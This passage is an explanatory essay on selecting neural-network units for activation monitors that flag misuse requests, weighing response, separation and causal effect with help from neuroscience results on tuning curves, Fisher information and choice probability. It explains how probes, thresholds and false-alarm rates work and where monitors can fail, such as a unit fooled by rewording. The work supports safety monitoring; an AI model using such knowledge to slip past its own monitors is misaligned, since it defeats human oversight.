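# Choosing which internal units to monitor when peak activation and decision relevance come apart

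## What a monitor reads, and three ways a unit can matter

Activation monitoring means reading a neural network's internal numbers while it runs and raising an alarm when they resemble those that accompany some kind of trouble. The network is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents. It processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every token each of its layers computes a list of numbers, often thousands long. These numbers carry a good deal of information about the text and exist before the user sees any reply, so a monitor can sometimes catch a request for help with a crime before the model has written a word.

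Companies already run such monitors on live traffic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a small classifier that reads the model's activations on all traffic to detect misuse for hacking, and passes whatever it flags to a separate language model to check. Google DeepMind's work in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) contributed to similar monitors on the public versions of Gemini. Much of the appeal is that the model computes its activations anyway, so the monitor adds only the small amount of computation needed to read them.

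Someone still has to choose what a monitor reads. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) contains two test requests that are useful for considering a monitor for counterfeiting. In one, the user asks which printer can make passable twenty-pound notes at home. The other replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money", the prop cash that actors use. The two requests form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ only in the part that decides the label. The monitor should flag only the request about twenty-pound notes.

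### From activations to an alarm

A unit is anything inside the network that gives one number per input, called its activation. A single neuron is the obvious example. Another is a direction, which is a list of weights, one for each number in a layer. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the direction's activation.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some property from activations. In its linear form it is little more than a direction with an offset. If $x_1, \dots, x_d$ are the activations it reads, it computes

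$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The second formula converts the raw score $s$ into a number $p$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until $p$ is near 1 on labelled counterfeiting requests and near 0 on harmless ones. The $x$'s can be the activations of every unit in a layer or of a few hand-picked units, though hand-picking limits what the probe can learn.

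A request has many tokens, so the monitor also needs a rule for combining their scores. The simplest rule is to average them, but one bad sentence in a very long conversation may barely change the average. Kramár and colleagues therefore also built probes that use only the highest-scoring token.

The monitor raises an alarm when the score $p$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The hit rate is the share of harmful requests that trigger the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that do. Suppose three counterfeiting requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless requests about stage money score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.65, the monitor flags two of the counterfeiting requests and none of the stage-money requests. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 flags all three counterfeiting requests and one stage-money request.

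AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate harmful cases from harmless ones, without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The six requests above make nine harmful-harmless pairs. The harmful request scores higher in eight of them (the exception pairs a harmful request at 0.4 with a harmless one at 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

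Builders tend to fix the false-alarm rate first and then measure the hit rate. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, set their threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. At that threshold, their more elaborate probe, which keeps a memory of earlier tokens, caught 93.1% of harmful passages. Whether 5% is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. If one request in ten thousand concerns counterfeiting, a 5% false-alarm rate means about 500 false alarms for every real request. That would be unworkable if each alarm led to a refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* points out that a first stage can tolerate more false alarms if it only escalates to a stronger classifier.

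### Sparse autoencoders and how their features get names

Single neurons make awkward units, because many of them respond strongly to several concepts that have nothing to do with one another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give this as a reason to look for other units. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a popular way of finding them. It is a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. In the notation of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, with $x$ for the layer's numbers at one token,

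$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. It turns $x$ into a much longer list $a$, in which each entry is one feature's activation. Nearly every entry is zero because the function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero and, in many versions, small positive ones too. The second equation is the decoder, which computes $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Each feature has a decoder direction, which is one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation and adds the results. Training rewards a close match between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ and penalises activity in $a$, so the network learns to represent each token with few features. Arad and colleagues worked with SAEs of about 16,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google whose layers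 hold 2,304 numbers each.

An SAE is trained without a list of concepts, so its features have numbers but no names. The usual way to name a feature is to run a large corpus through the model, collect the texts on which the feature's activation is highest (its top-activating examples), and look for what they have in common. If they all concern cash, the feature becomes the "money" feature. This method is popular because it needs no labels, one pass over the corpus covers every feature, and software can read the examples. But the name describes only the inputs that activate the feature, not its decoder direction, which is what the feature contributes to the state that later layers use.

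Finding out how a unit affects the output requires intervening on it and observing what changes. Two common interventions are ablation, which removes the unit's contribution or sets it to its average, and steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, $x + \alpha v$.

### Response, separation and effect

A researcher who says that a unit "matters" for counterfeiting may mean that its activation rises strongly when the concept is present (response), that its activations tell two cases apart (separation), or that the model's output would change if the unit's activity changed (effect, or decision relevance). Response is defined relative to a concept, separation relative to a pair of cases, and effect relative to an output that somebody cares about.

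Suppose a model refuses 95% of counterfeiting requests, and its builders measure three of its units. The numbers are invented.

| Unit | Average activation, counterfeiting requests | Average activation, stage-money requests | AUROC between the two | Counterfeiting requests refused after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Money" | 8.0 | 7.9 | 0.53 | 95% |
| "Real currency" | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 95% |
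| "Asks for instructions" | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 30% |

The "money" unit has by far the strongest response, so anyone looking for a counterfeiting monitor through top-activating examples would find it quickly. It would distinguish counterfeiting requests from requests for soup recipes, but it is nearly useless here because it also responds to stage money. The "real currency" unit responds much more weakly but separates the two groups almost perfectly, because its activation hardly varies within each group. Removing it, however, doesn't change how often the model refuses. Only removing the "asks for instructions" unit makes refusals drop sharply, which might happen if the model refuses when it detects both a crime and a request for help with it. A monitor on that unit would also flag requests for soup recipes.

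These differences occur in real units. Arad and colleagues scored SAE features on how well the tokens that most activate a feature match the tokens its decoder direction promotes, and on how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of those promoted tokens. Features that scored high on both were rare. One early-layer feature fires on the word "primary", and strongly amplifying it made the model keep repeating "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying another feature, in a late layer, produces fluent sentences about hair, but none of its top-activating tokens were among the hair words it promotes, so those examples would have given no reason to label it "hair".

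More surprisingly, a unit can separate two kinds of input without affecting the model's output, as Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) show in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, alongside matched questions about real ones. A linear probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 1.000 from the fifth layer on, and one SAE feature fired on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones. Yet the model was just as likely to make up an answer when they amplified that feature by up to 50 times, or when they ablated the 500 neurons in one layer that best distinguished the two kinds of question. They attribute this to a much larger signal, which mostly copies the entity's name into the reply, swamping the one that marks the entity as fake.

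The samples were small (50 questions of each kind), and an ablation that changes nothing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may use a copy of the same information held elsewhere. Steering with one separating direction, which the researchers built by hand from the model's output vocabulary, did reduce fabrication, from about 70% to about 40%. So near-perfect separation tells you very little about whether a direction has an effect or how large it is.

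Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report in *Detection Without Correction* that steering seven models of up to 7 billion parameters along the direction their probes had found corrected none of the models' wrong answers to trivia questions, at any of six strengths. I would give this result less weight, because steering towards "true" cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, and the probes were mediocre, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73.

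Other work compares directions by the angle between them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) found that probe directions for detecting whether a text involves a given value are almost perpendicular to the directions that steer the model towards that value. The cosines ranged from 0.01 to 0.09, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The two kinds of direction are calculated differently. A probe direction marks the boundary between two groups of texts, while a steering direction is the average shift in activations when the model writes the desired kind of text. But the angle doesn't show whether a unit has an effect. Galeone and colleagues got a near-perpendicular result even for a behaviour that was easy to steer, and concluded that an intervention is the only way to find out.

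That behaviour was output format, meaning whether the model wraps its data in code markers. A single direction both separated the two formats and switched between them. The same may be true of refusal. Galeone and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Arditi and colleagues, in which ablating the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts also removes refusals. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) found that simple measures of separation correlate strongly with how well steering works, even after controlling for layer and dataset. Separation is therefore a reasonable hint of effect across many concepts, though it does not reliably show that any one unit has an effect.

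Of the three properties, separation is the most obvious basis for choosing what to monitor, because a monitor's job is to tell cases apart, and an alarm can work on information that the model never uses. But separation is only measured on the examples at hand. A unit that responds to the word "stage" separates the minimal pair perfectly, yet an alarm based on it would miss a counterfeiter who asks for stage money good enough to fool a cashier. A unit that the reply depends on is at least tied to what the model is about to do, which gives some reason to hope that it will still work when the wording changes, although the "asks for instructions" unit shows that a unit can affect the reply without being useful as an alarm. Response is the easiest property to measure and to explain to a colleague. Neuroscientists faced the same choice long before anyone monitored a language model, when they found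 that neurons tuned away from a stimulus can carry more information about a small change in it than neurons tuned to it.

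## Coarse or fine: how the task decides which units are informative

A neuron that is excellent for telling some stimuli apart can be useless for others, so the first step in choosing units is to specify which cases they have to separate. The "money" unit could separate counterfeiting requests from soup recipes, which is coarse discrimination because the inputs are very different, but it failed to separate counterfeiting requests from requests about stage money, which is fine discrimination because the inputs are nearly identical. Neuroscientists have explained mathematically why a unit can be good at one and bad at the other when stimuli vary along a scale, such as a pattern's direction of motion.

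### From a tuning curve to Fisher information

A tuning curve $f(s)$ is a neuron's average response plotted against some property $s$ of the stimulus. To measure one, an experimenter shows an animal a pattern of dots drifting in some direction, counts the spikes (electrical pulses) that a neuron fires in a fixed period, repeats this many times, and then does the same for other directions. Many neurons have a bell-shaped curve, and the stimulus at the top of the bell is the neuron's preferred stimulus. The usual idealisation is a Gaussian,

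$$f(s) = A\,e^{-(s-s_0)^2/2w^2},$$

where $s_0$ is the preferred stimulus, $A$ is the average response to it, and $w$ is the width of the curve. At a distance $w$ from the preferred stimulus, the response has fallen to 61% of $A$.

A neuron does not necessarily carry the most information about its preferred stimulus. Yarrow and Seriès (2015), in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, warn that this stimulus is a convenient label for the neuron but an unreliable guide to what it contributes. Naming an SAE feature after its top-activating examples involves a similar assumption, that the feature carries the most information about the inputs that activate it most.

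The average response isn't enough to settle the matter, because the same stimulus produces a different spike count each time. Two stimuli are easy to tell apart if their average responses differ by a lot compared with this spread, which is what d-prime measures:

$$d' = \frac{|f(s_2) - f(s_1)|}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical standard deviation of the response. With Gaussian noise of equal variance, a $d'$ of 0 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5, a $d'$ of 1 to about 0.76, and a $d'$ of 3 to about 0.98.

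Now suppose that the two stimuli are only a small distance $\delta$ apart. Their average responses differ by about $f'(s)\,\delta$, where $f'(s)$ is the slope of the tuning curve, so $d' \approx |f'(s)|\,\delta/\sigma$. Squaring this and dividing by $\delta^2$ leaves a quantity that doesn't depend on how far apart the stimuli are:

$$J(s) = \frac{f'(s)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

This is the neuron's Fisher information when its noise has the same spread at every stimulus. Real spike counts are usually noisier when the neuron fires more. A common model is Poisson noise, in which the variance equals the average count, so a neuron that averages 25 spikes has a standard deviation of 5. Putting $f(s)$ in place of $\sigma^2$ gives

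$$J(s) = \frac{f'(s)^2}{f(s)}.$$

The substitution is a shortcut, but the general definition leads to the same place. Yarrow (2014), in *Analysing the Information Contributions and Anatomical Arrangement of Neurons in Population Codes*, states it as

$$J(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\log p(r \mid s)\right)^2\right],$$

which measures how quickly the probability of a response $r$ changes as the stimulus changes. For Poisson counts, $\log p(r \mid s) = r\log f(s) - f(s) - \log r!$, and its derivative is $f'(s)\,(r - f(s))/f(s)$. The average of $(r-f(s))^2$ is the variance, $f(s)$, so the average of the squared derivative is $f'(s)^2/f(s)$. The definition also gives Fisher information a second use: no unbiased estimate of the stimulus from the neuron's response can have a variance smaller than $1/J(s)$.

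At the peak of the curve the slope is zero, and therefore so is the Fisher information. The neuron fires more there than anywhere else, but a small change in the stimulus leaves its average response almost exactly where it was. (If the spread of the responses changed with the stimulus while the average stood still, the spread could carry some information. With Poisson noise the two level off together.)

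To find where Fisher information is greatest, write $x$ for the distance from the preferred stimulus. The slope of the Gaussian has size $f(s)\,x/w^2$, so

$$J_{\text{constant}} = \frac{A^2x^2}{\sigma^2w^4}\,e^{-x^2/w^2}, \qquad J_{\text{Poisson}} = \frac{A\,x^2}{w^4}\,e^{-x^2/2w^2}.$$

Setting the derivative of each to zero gives a maximum at $x = w$, the steepest point of the curve, for constant noise, and at $x = \sqrt{2}\,w$, about $1.41w$, for Poisson noise. The Poisson maximum is further out because the neuron fires less there and so is less noisy. Between $w$ and $\sqrt{2}\,w$, this drop in noise outweighs the gentler slope. For $w = 40°$, the maxima are 40° and about 57° from the curve's peak.

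The second result assumes that the neuron is silent when the stimulus is far from its preference. Most neurons fire a little all the time, and this baseline adds noise even there. If the neuron's peak rises 50 spikes above a baseline of 10, the best position moves closer to the peak, from 57° to about 50°. The exact position isn't critical, since a Poisson neuron without a baseline still has 82% of its maximum Fisher information at the steepest point.

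### A worked example with two neurons

Suppose two neurons have Poisson noise, no baseline, a peak of 50 spikes and a width of 40°. One prefers 0° and the other 40°. In the formula for $d'$, $\sigma$ is the square root of the average of the two variances.

| Stimuli to tell apart | Average counts, neuron preferring 0° | $d'$ | Average counts, neuron preferring 40° | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2° and +2° | 49.9 and 49.9 | 0 | 28.8 and 31.8 | 0.55 |
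| 0° and 180° | 50.0 and 0.0 | 10 | 30.3 and 0.1 | 7.7 |

In the fine task, the neuron preferring 0° fires strongly at both stimuli, and its spike count does not distinguish them. The neuron preferring 40° fires much less, but its average count rises by 3.0 spikes between −2° and +2°. The standard deviation is 5.5 spikes, so $d'$ is 0.55, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. A neuron preferring −40° would be equally useful, but its count would fall instead of rising.

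The neuron preferring 0° has a $d'$ of exactly 0 only because the two stimuli lie symmetrically around its peak. Moving them to 0° and 4° raises its $d'$ only to 0.04. Fisher information adds up across neurons whose noise is independent, as in the population totals of *Neural Correlates of Learning Pure Tones or Natural Sounds*, a study of auditory cortex. Four neurons preferring 40° would therefore reach a combined $d'$ of 1.1, while a hundred neurons preferring 0° would still have a $d'$ of 0 for the symmetrical pair. When neurons share noise, their information no longer simply adds up.

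In the coarse task, the order reverses. Both neurons are nearly silent at 180°, so the better one is the one that fires more at 0°. But both are close to perfect, and the gap between 10 and 7.7 matters in practice only if spikes are scarce. If the neurons fired 25 times fewer spikes, with a peak of 2, the AUROCs would be about 0.93 for the neuron preferring 0° and 0.85 for the other.

The neuron on the slope remains more informative at larger separations than the term "fine discrimination" might suggest. If one stimulus stays at 0° and the other is 30° away, on the side opposite 40°, the neuron preferring 40° has a $d'$ of 4.3, while the neuron preferring 0° has a $d'$ of only 1.9. The two values become equal at a separation of about 73°.

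Yarrow and Seriès's rule of thumb gives a similar figure. In their simulations of 81 neurons, the task switched from fine to coarse when the stimuli were about as far apart as the tuning curve's flank is wide. They define the flank's width as the curve's height divided by its steepest slope, which is the distance the curve would take to rise from bottom to top at that slope. For a Gaussian this is $1.65w$, or 66° in the example. Whether a task is coarse or fine therefore depends on the neuron as well as the stimuli. A separation of 50° is fine for a neuron with a width of 40° and coarse for one with a width of 20°.

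Teng and Levy (2013), in *Where are the most informative neurons?*, modeled two competing neurons, or pools of neurons, across the whole range of tasks. They concluded that almost any position on the tuning curve, from the peak out to 1.4 widths away, is the best one for some discrimination. For fine discrimination, the best position was further into the tail than the steepest point under most conditions. The work is a one-page conference abstract, so it deserves less weight than the longer studies, but the Poisson calculation supports its outer limit, giving a very close value of $\sqrt{2}$ widths.

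They also show that the pattern would be easy to miss in recordings. They simulated 620 neurons distinguishing directions 3° either side of a central one, with tuning widths that averaged 47° but varied widely. The neurons' $d'$ values were highly scattered when plotted against the distance between each neuron's preferred direction and the stimulus, with only a weak peak near 70°. Dividing each distance by that neuron's own tuning width made the peak much clearer. An experimenter who looked only for neurons tuned 70° away would have mixed narrowly tuned neurons that barely fired with broadly tuned ones still firing near their maximum rate.

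### When many stimuli are possible

The worked example starts with only two possibilities. An animal looking at the world usually faces many more, and Fisher information is then an incomplete guide. *How Do Neurons Look at the World?* (Solla, 2006) describes the puzzle this created. A neuron's most informative responses were on the slope of its tuning curve when calculated with Fisher information, but near the peak when calculated with mutual information, the average amount that a response reveals about which stimulus occurred.

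Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, traced the disagreement to noise. They used a measure called stimulus-specific information, or SSI, which takes two steps to calculate. The first step gives each possible response $r$ a score for how much it reduces uncertainty about the stimulus:

$$i(r) = H[S] - H[S \mid r], \qquad H[S] = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s).$$

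$H[S]$ is the uncertainty before the response, in bits, and $H[S \mid r]$ is the same formula applied to the probabilities that remain once the response is known. If four directions are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A response that only one direction could have caused removes all of it and scores 2 bits, while a response that leaves two directions equally likely scores 1 bit. The second step averages the scores over the responses that a given stimulus produces:

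$$\text{SSI}(s) = \sum_r p(r \mid s)\,i(r).$$

A direction that produces each of those two responses half the time has an SSI of 1.5 bits. The stimulus with the highest SSI is the neuron's best-encoded stimulus.

Butts and Goldman applied this to a model neuron with a Gaussian tuning curve 30° wide, with every direction equally likely. When noise was low, the best-encoded stimuli were 37° either side of the peak, just outside the steepest points of the curve. When they quadrupled the noise, the best-encoded stimulus moved to the peak.

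This happens because noise makes some spike counts more ambiguous than others. With little noise, a middling count points to a narrow range of directions on each flank, because the curve is steep there and few directions share that average. With more noise, the same count could also come from a direction with a lower or higher average. A very high count still points to the region around the peak, because no direction has a higher average and noise can only have raised the count. Low counts give little information at any noise level because every direction far from the preferred one produces them.

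Real neurons can be most informative at the peak or on the slopes of their tuning curves, depending on how noisy they are. Butts and Goldman used published measurements of neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, that respond to the orientation of edges. A neuron with average properties, firing 39 spikes at its peak, was noisy enough that it best encoded its preferred orientation. A neuron with three times the firing rate, and hence relatively less noise, best encoded orientations on its slopes, although it encoded the peak nearly as well. Crickets have four neurons that respond to wind direction, and at the noise levels measured in the animal, each best encoded directions 67° from its peak. Tripling the noise in the model moved the best-encoded direction to the peak.

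When only two stimuli are possible, noise makes them harder to tell apart but doesn't change which part of the tuning curve is most informative. Butts and Goldman found that for directions 3° either side of a central one, the slope was more informative than the peak at every noise level, even at 16 times the original noise. For opposite directions, the peak was more informative at every noise level. The same holds in the worked example, where dividing all the spike counts by 25 divides every $d'$ by five but doesn't change the ranking of the two neurons. Noise affects whether the slope or the peak is more informative only when the possible stimuli include both near and distant alternatives, because it obscures fine distinctions first.

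This bears on monitors if "noise" includes, as it does for Butts and Goldman, any variation caused by aspects of the stimulus that the tuning curve leaves out. A language model has little of a neuron's randomness, because it computes essentially the same activations each time it reads the same text. But two counterfeiting requests can differ in length, tone and language, and a unit's activation will vary with them. By analogy, a monitor that only has to separate real currency from stage money should use units whose activation differs between the two, however noisy those units are. A monitor that screens all traffic, including soup recipes as well as stage money, benefits more from units that respond strongly, particularly if its fine-grained units are unreliable.

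### Larger populations and other curves

Adding neurons has much the same effect as reducing noise, because independent errors partly cancel. Butts and Goldman measured one neuron's contribution to a group by its marginal SSI, the difference between the group's SSI with and without that neuron. For a cricket neuron considered alone, three times the measured noise was enough to move the best-encoded direction to the peak, but when the other three neurons were included, it took five times the measured noise.

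Yarrow extended the calculation to populations of up to 256 neurons. Above about 50 neurons, each one was most informative on the slopes of its tuning curve, as Fisher information predicts, even when spikes were counted for only 10 to 30 milliseconds. In small, noisy populations, neurons could be most informative at the peak instead. With four neurons and no baseline firing, the slopes were more informative only if spikes were counted for at least about 33 milliseconds. With a baseline of 5 spikes per second, a tenth of the height of the tuning curve, that minimum rose to about 285 milliseconds. Even a small baseline makes every neuron noisy, including those that would otherwise be silent.

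Population size mattered far less in tasks with two alternatives. In those tasks, Yarrow and Seriès found that the distance between the stimuli determines whether the slope or the peak is more informative, as Butts and Goldman had found for single neurons. Adding a third or fourth alternative at equal spacing pushed the result towards the coarse case, because the outermost stimuli were then two or three steps apart.

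All of this concerns tuning curves with a peak. Many neurons instead respond more strongly as a stimulus grows, such as a sound getting louder, until their response levels off. Their tuning curves are S-shaped, with one slope between a flat baseline and a flat top. Yarrow and Seriès found that fine discrimination is again best in the middle of the slope. For coarse discrimination, the best-encoded stimulus is near one end of the slope, and which end depends on the noise and the number of neurons.

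A strong response also does less to identify the stimulus when a neuron has an S-shaped tuning curve, because every stimulus on the flat top produces one. If the top covers a wider range of stimuli than the baseline does, and noise is high, a low spike count narrows down the possibilities more than a high one, and silence is the most informative response. Whether units in language models have peaked curves, S-shaped curves or neither has to be measured, but the possibility of S-shaped curves is a good reason not to judge a unit only by the inputs that activate it most.

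An intermediate response from a neuron with a bell-shaped tuning curve can come from either side of the peak, an ambiguity that an S-shaped curve avoids. Yarrow and Seriès compared single neurons with the two kinds of curve at two noise levels. On the slope, they found SSI values of about 3.5 and 4.5 bits for the S-shaped curve, and about 2.5 and 3.5 bits for the bell-shaped one. The one-bit difference is the information about which side of the peak the stimulus is on, which other neurons in a population can usually supply.

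Fisher information cannot detect this problem because it depends only on the immediate neighbourhood of a stimulus. Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information*, compare a bell-shaped curve with a steadily rising one. The two have equally steep slopes at every stimulus and the same constant noise, so their Fisher information is identical everywhere, yet only the rising curve shows whether the stimulus is above or below zero. A builder who ranked units by Fisher information alone could therefore choose one that confuses two very different inputs.

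SSI covers distant stimuli but has faults. Laquitaine, Azeglio and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing stimulus-specific sensory neural information via diffusion models*, point out that SSI is only one of infinitely many ways to divide a neuron's total information among individual stimuli. It also isn't local, because a change in a neuron's tuning around one stimulus changes SSI even for distant stimuli where the neuron's behavior is unchanged. Their alternative blurs the stimulus by increasing amounts, calculates Fisher information at each level of blur, and adds up the results. This covers both fine and coarse differences without that side effect.

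The criticism makes the exact figure of 37° less meaningful. Butts and Goldman found the same shift from slope to peak with two other measures of information, but at least one of those has the same fault, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. The underlying explanation is better supported, because the contrast between coarse and fine tasks also appears in $d'$ calculations that don't use SSI.

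Yarrow and Seriès note that SSI can also be negative for rare stimuli, because the first evidence of something unusual makes an observer less certain. This oddity matters more for alarms. Suppose that one request in ten thousand concerns counterfeiting. Before a monitor processes a request, the uncertainty about whether it concerns counterfeiting is only about 0.001 bits. A response that raises the chance of counterfeiting to 50% raises the uncertainty to a full bit, which SSI counts as a loss of information, even though the response would be extremely valuable for a safety monitor. SSI explains well why strong and moderate responses are useful for different purposes, but $d'$ or AUROC on the cases that matter is a better basis for choosing units to monitor for rare events.

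### Informative units and used units

Every calculation so far uses only the neuron's tuning curve and its noise, except that SSI also uses how common each stimulus is. None of them includes the neuron's outgoing connections. Suppose two animals have identical visual neurons, but one bases its decisions on the neurons that fire most and the other gives the most weight to neurons whose tuning curves are steep near the stimulus. The Fisher information is the same in both animals, but the first would be much worse at telling −2° from +2° than it could be with the same neurons, because the ones it relies on barely distinguish the two.

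The mathematics therefore sets a limit on how well any reader of these neurons could do, and shows which neurons a good reader would rely on. The network itself may rely on different units. Yarrow and Seriès make a similar point about brains, where the information in a population is less relevant if later processing doesn't fully use it. They suggest testing whether the most informative neurons also contribute most to decisions. They consider this easiest in tasks with two alternatives, because the experimenter can change which neurons are informative by moving the stimuli closer together or further apart.

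## What experiments found about neurons tuned away from the stimulus

When a judgment is difficult, brains seem to rely more on informative neurons than on the most active ones, though much of the evidence is indirect. Most experimenters have tested this with fields of moving dots, because they know where to find the relevant neurons. Most cells in the middle temporal area of the visual cortex (MT, or V5) have bell-shaped tuning curves for the direction of motion.

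### Recordings from monkeys

Researchers often use choice probability to identify neurons whose activity is related to a decision. It measures how well fluctuations in one neuron's firing predict an animal's choice while the stimulus stays the same. It is calculated like an AUROC, by comparing trials on which the animal chose the option that the neuron responds to more strongly with trials on which it chose the other. Choice probability is the chance that the neuron fired more on a random trial from the first group than on one from the second, so 0.5 means no relationship. An association does not necessarily mean that the neuron drives the choice.

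In easy tasks, the association between a neuron's firing and the animal's decision is strongest for the neurons that fire most. *Defining the V5/MT neuronal pool for perceptual decisions* (Krug, Curnow and Parker, 2016) describes an experiment by Bosking and Maunsell in which monkeys had to notice when dots began to move together. A measure similar to choice probability was highest for neurons tuned close to the direction of motion and fell steadily for those tuned further away.

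Purushothaman and Bradley (2005) made the task much harder. In *Neural population code for fine perceptual decisions in area MT*, their monkeys could tell apart directions only 1° to 2° apart. Very few individual neurons were nearly this precise. The average choice probability was small but above chance, and it was larger for the more sensitive neurons. Purushothaman and Bradley concluded that the decision draws on a large, diffuse pool of neurons, including weakly responding ones, with the most sensitive neurons weighted more heavily. Jazayeri and Movshon (2006), in *Optimal representation of sensory information by neural populations*, state that neurons with preferred directions quite far from the two alternatives had more weight in the monkeys' choices than neurons tuned to the alternatives.

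The slope argument predicts this result, but Krug and colleagues point out a limitation of the experiment. The experiment used the same stimuli for every neuron, so a neuron's preferred direction determined both how much it fired and how sensitive it was. The experiment therefore could not show whether firing or sensitivity mattered.

Krug and colleagues separated a neuron's activation from its relevance to the decision by changing a part of the stimulus that the monkeys could ignore. Two monkeys watched a transparent cylinder made of moving dots and reported which way it was rotating. The answer depended on whether the dots moving one way were in front of or behind the dots moving the other way. On some trials, the dots moved along the recorded neuron's preferred axis. On others, the researchers tilted the cylinder by 20° to 80°, which reduced the neuron's firing to an average of 55% of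 its rate along the preferred axis but left the task unchanged.

The neurons remained almost as sensitive when they fired less. For 42 neurons tested both ways, the average depth difference that a neuron could reliably signal was 0.015° with the preferred motion and 0.018° with the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Average choice probability was also similar, 0.64 with the preferred motion and 0.62 with the other. Across all 161 measurements, choice probability had essentially no correlation with firing rate (−0.04). A low threshold means high sensitivity, and the correlation between choice probability and the neuron's threshold was −0.33 for preferred motion and −0.46 for the other.

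Sensitivity, not firing rate, therefore predicted a neuron's link to the decision. But correlations of that size leave at least about four fifths of the variation unexplained, and when the monkeys were analyzed separately, the correlation was significant in only one. The experiment also doesn't directly test the slope argument, because the tilt moved the stimulus away from the neuron's preference in a property the monkeys weren't judging.

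In the same study, a neuron's choice probability for one version of the cylinder did not predict its choice probability for the other, which makes it hard to compile a fixed list of important neurons. One neuron had a choice probability of 0.92 for the version that drove it weakly and 0.44, no different from chance, for the version that drove it strongly, although it was tuned to the direction of rotation in both. A language model might likewise rely on a unit for one wording of a request but not another, even if the unit separates harmful from harmless requests in both wordings.

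### One rule for coarse and fine decisions

If different neurons matter in different tasks, the brain might seem to need a new set of weights for every task. Jazayeri and Movshon showed that it could manage with one. Their model calculates how likely each possible direction is, given the spikes that have arrived. Suppose neuron $i$ has the tuning curve $f_i(\theta)$ and fires $n_i$ spikes. With Poisson noise, the log of the probability of that count is again $n_i \log f_i(\theta) - f_i(\theta) - \log n_i!$, as in the derivation of Fisher information. If the neurons' noise is independent, the log likelihood for the whole population is the sum of these. The last term doesn't depend on the direction $\theta$. The middle terms add up to the same total for every direction if the neurons' preferences cover all directions evenly. The only part left that can favor one direction over another is

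$$\log L(\theta) = \sum_i n_i \log f_i(\theta).$$

Each neuron's spike count thus has a weight equal to the log of its tuning curve. Jazayeri and Movshon used a circular version of the Gaussian curve, for which the weight is $k\cos(\theta - \theta_i)$ plus a constant, where $\theta_i$ is the neuron's preferred direction and $k$ is larger for narrower curves. A spike from a neuron that prefers leftward motion is evidence for leftward motion, evidence against rightward motion, and no evidence about upward or downward motion.

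Choosing between two directions means comparing their likelihoods. If the alternatives lie $\delta/2$ on either side of a boundary at 0°, subtracting one log likelihood from the other gives

$$\log L(\delta/2) - \log L(-\delta/2) = 2k\sin(\delta/2)\sum_i n_i \sin\theta_i.$$

The weight on each neuron is proportional to $\sin\theta_i$, so neurons tuned 90° from the boundary always have the largest weights. If the alternatives are opposite directions, these neurons are the ones tuned to the alternatives. When the alternatives are only 12° apart, a neuron tuned to one of them has about 10% of the largest weight, because its spikes support both directions almost equally.

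A large weight has little effect if the neuron hardly fires, which is true of many neurons tuned 90° away. For close alternatives, the weight is approximately $\delta f_i'/f_i$, and switching from one alternative to the other changes the neuron's average spike count by about $\delta f_i'$. Multiplying the two gives $\delta^2 f_i'^2/f_i$, which is the neuron's Fisher information times $\delta^2$. In a fine task, the decision therefore depends most on neurons whose tuning curves are steep near the stimulus. This follows from comparing the two likelihoods, so the model needs no separate step to select those neurons.

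Similarly, training a linear probe can give almost no weight to a unit that responds strongly but equally for both labels, even if no one noticed this beforehand.

The model shows that a simple rule could produce both patterns, but it doesn't show that brains use that rule. It also leaves out the noise that neurons share, which Jazayeri and Movshon acknowledge is usually present. They argue that a realistic decoder couldn't correct for this noise anyway, because the correlations between neurons change from stimulus to stimulus.

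### Changing what people see

Experiments on people usually can't record single neurons, but they can disturb some neurons more than others and test which judgments get worse. One way is adaptation, in which a person looks at the same motion or tilt for a long time, temporarily weakening the neurons tuned to it. Judgments that depend on those neurons should then get worse.

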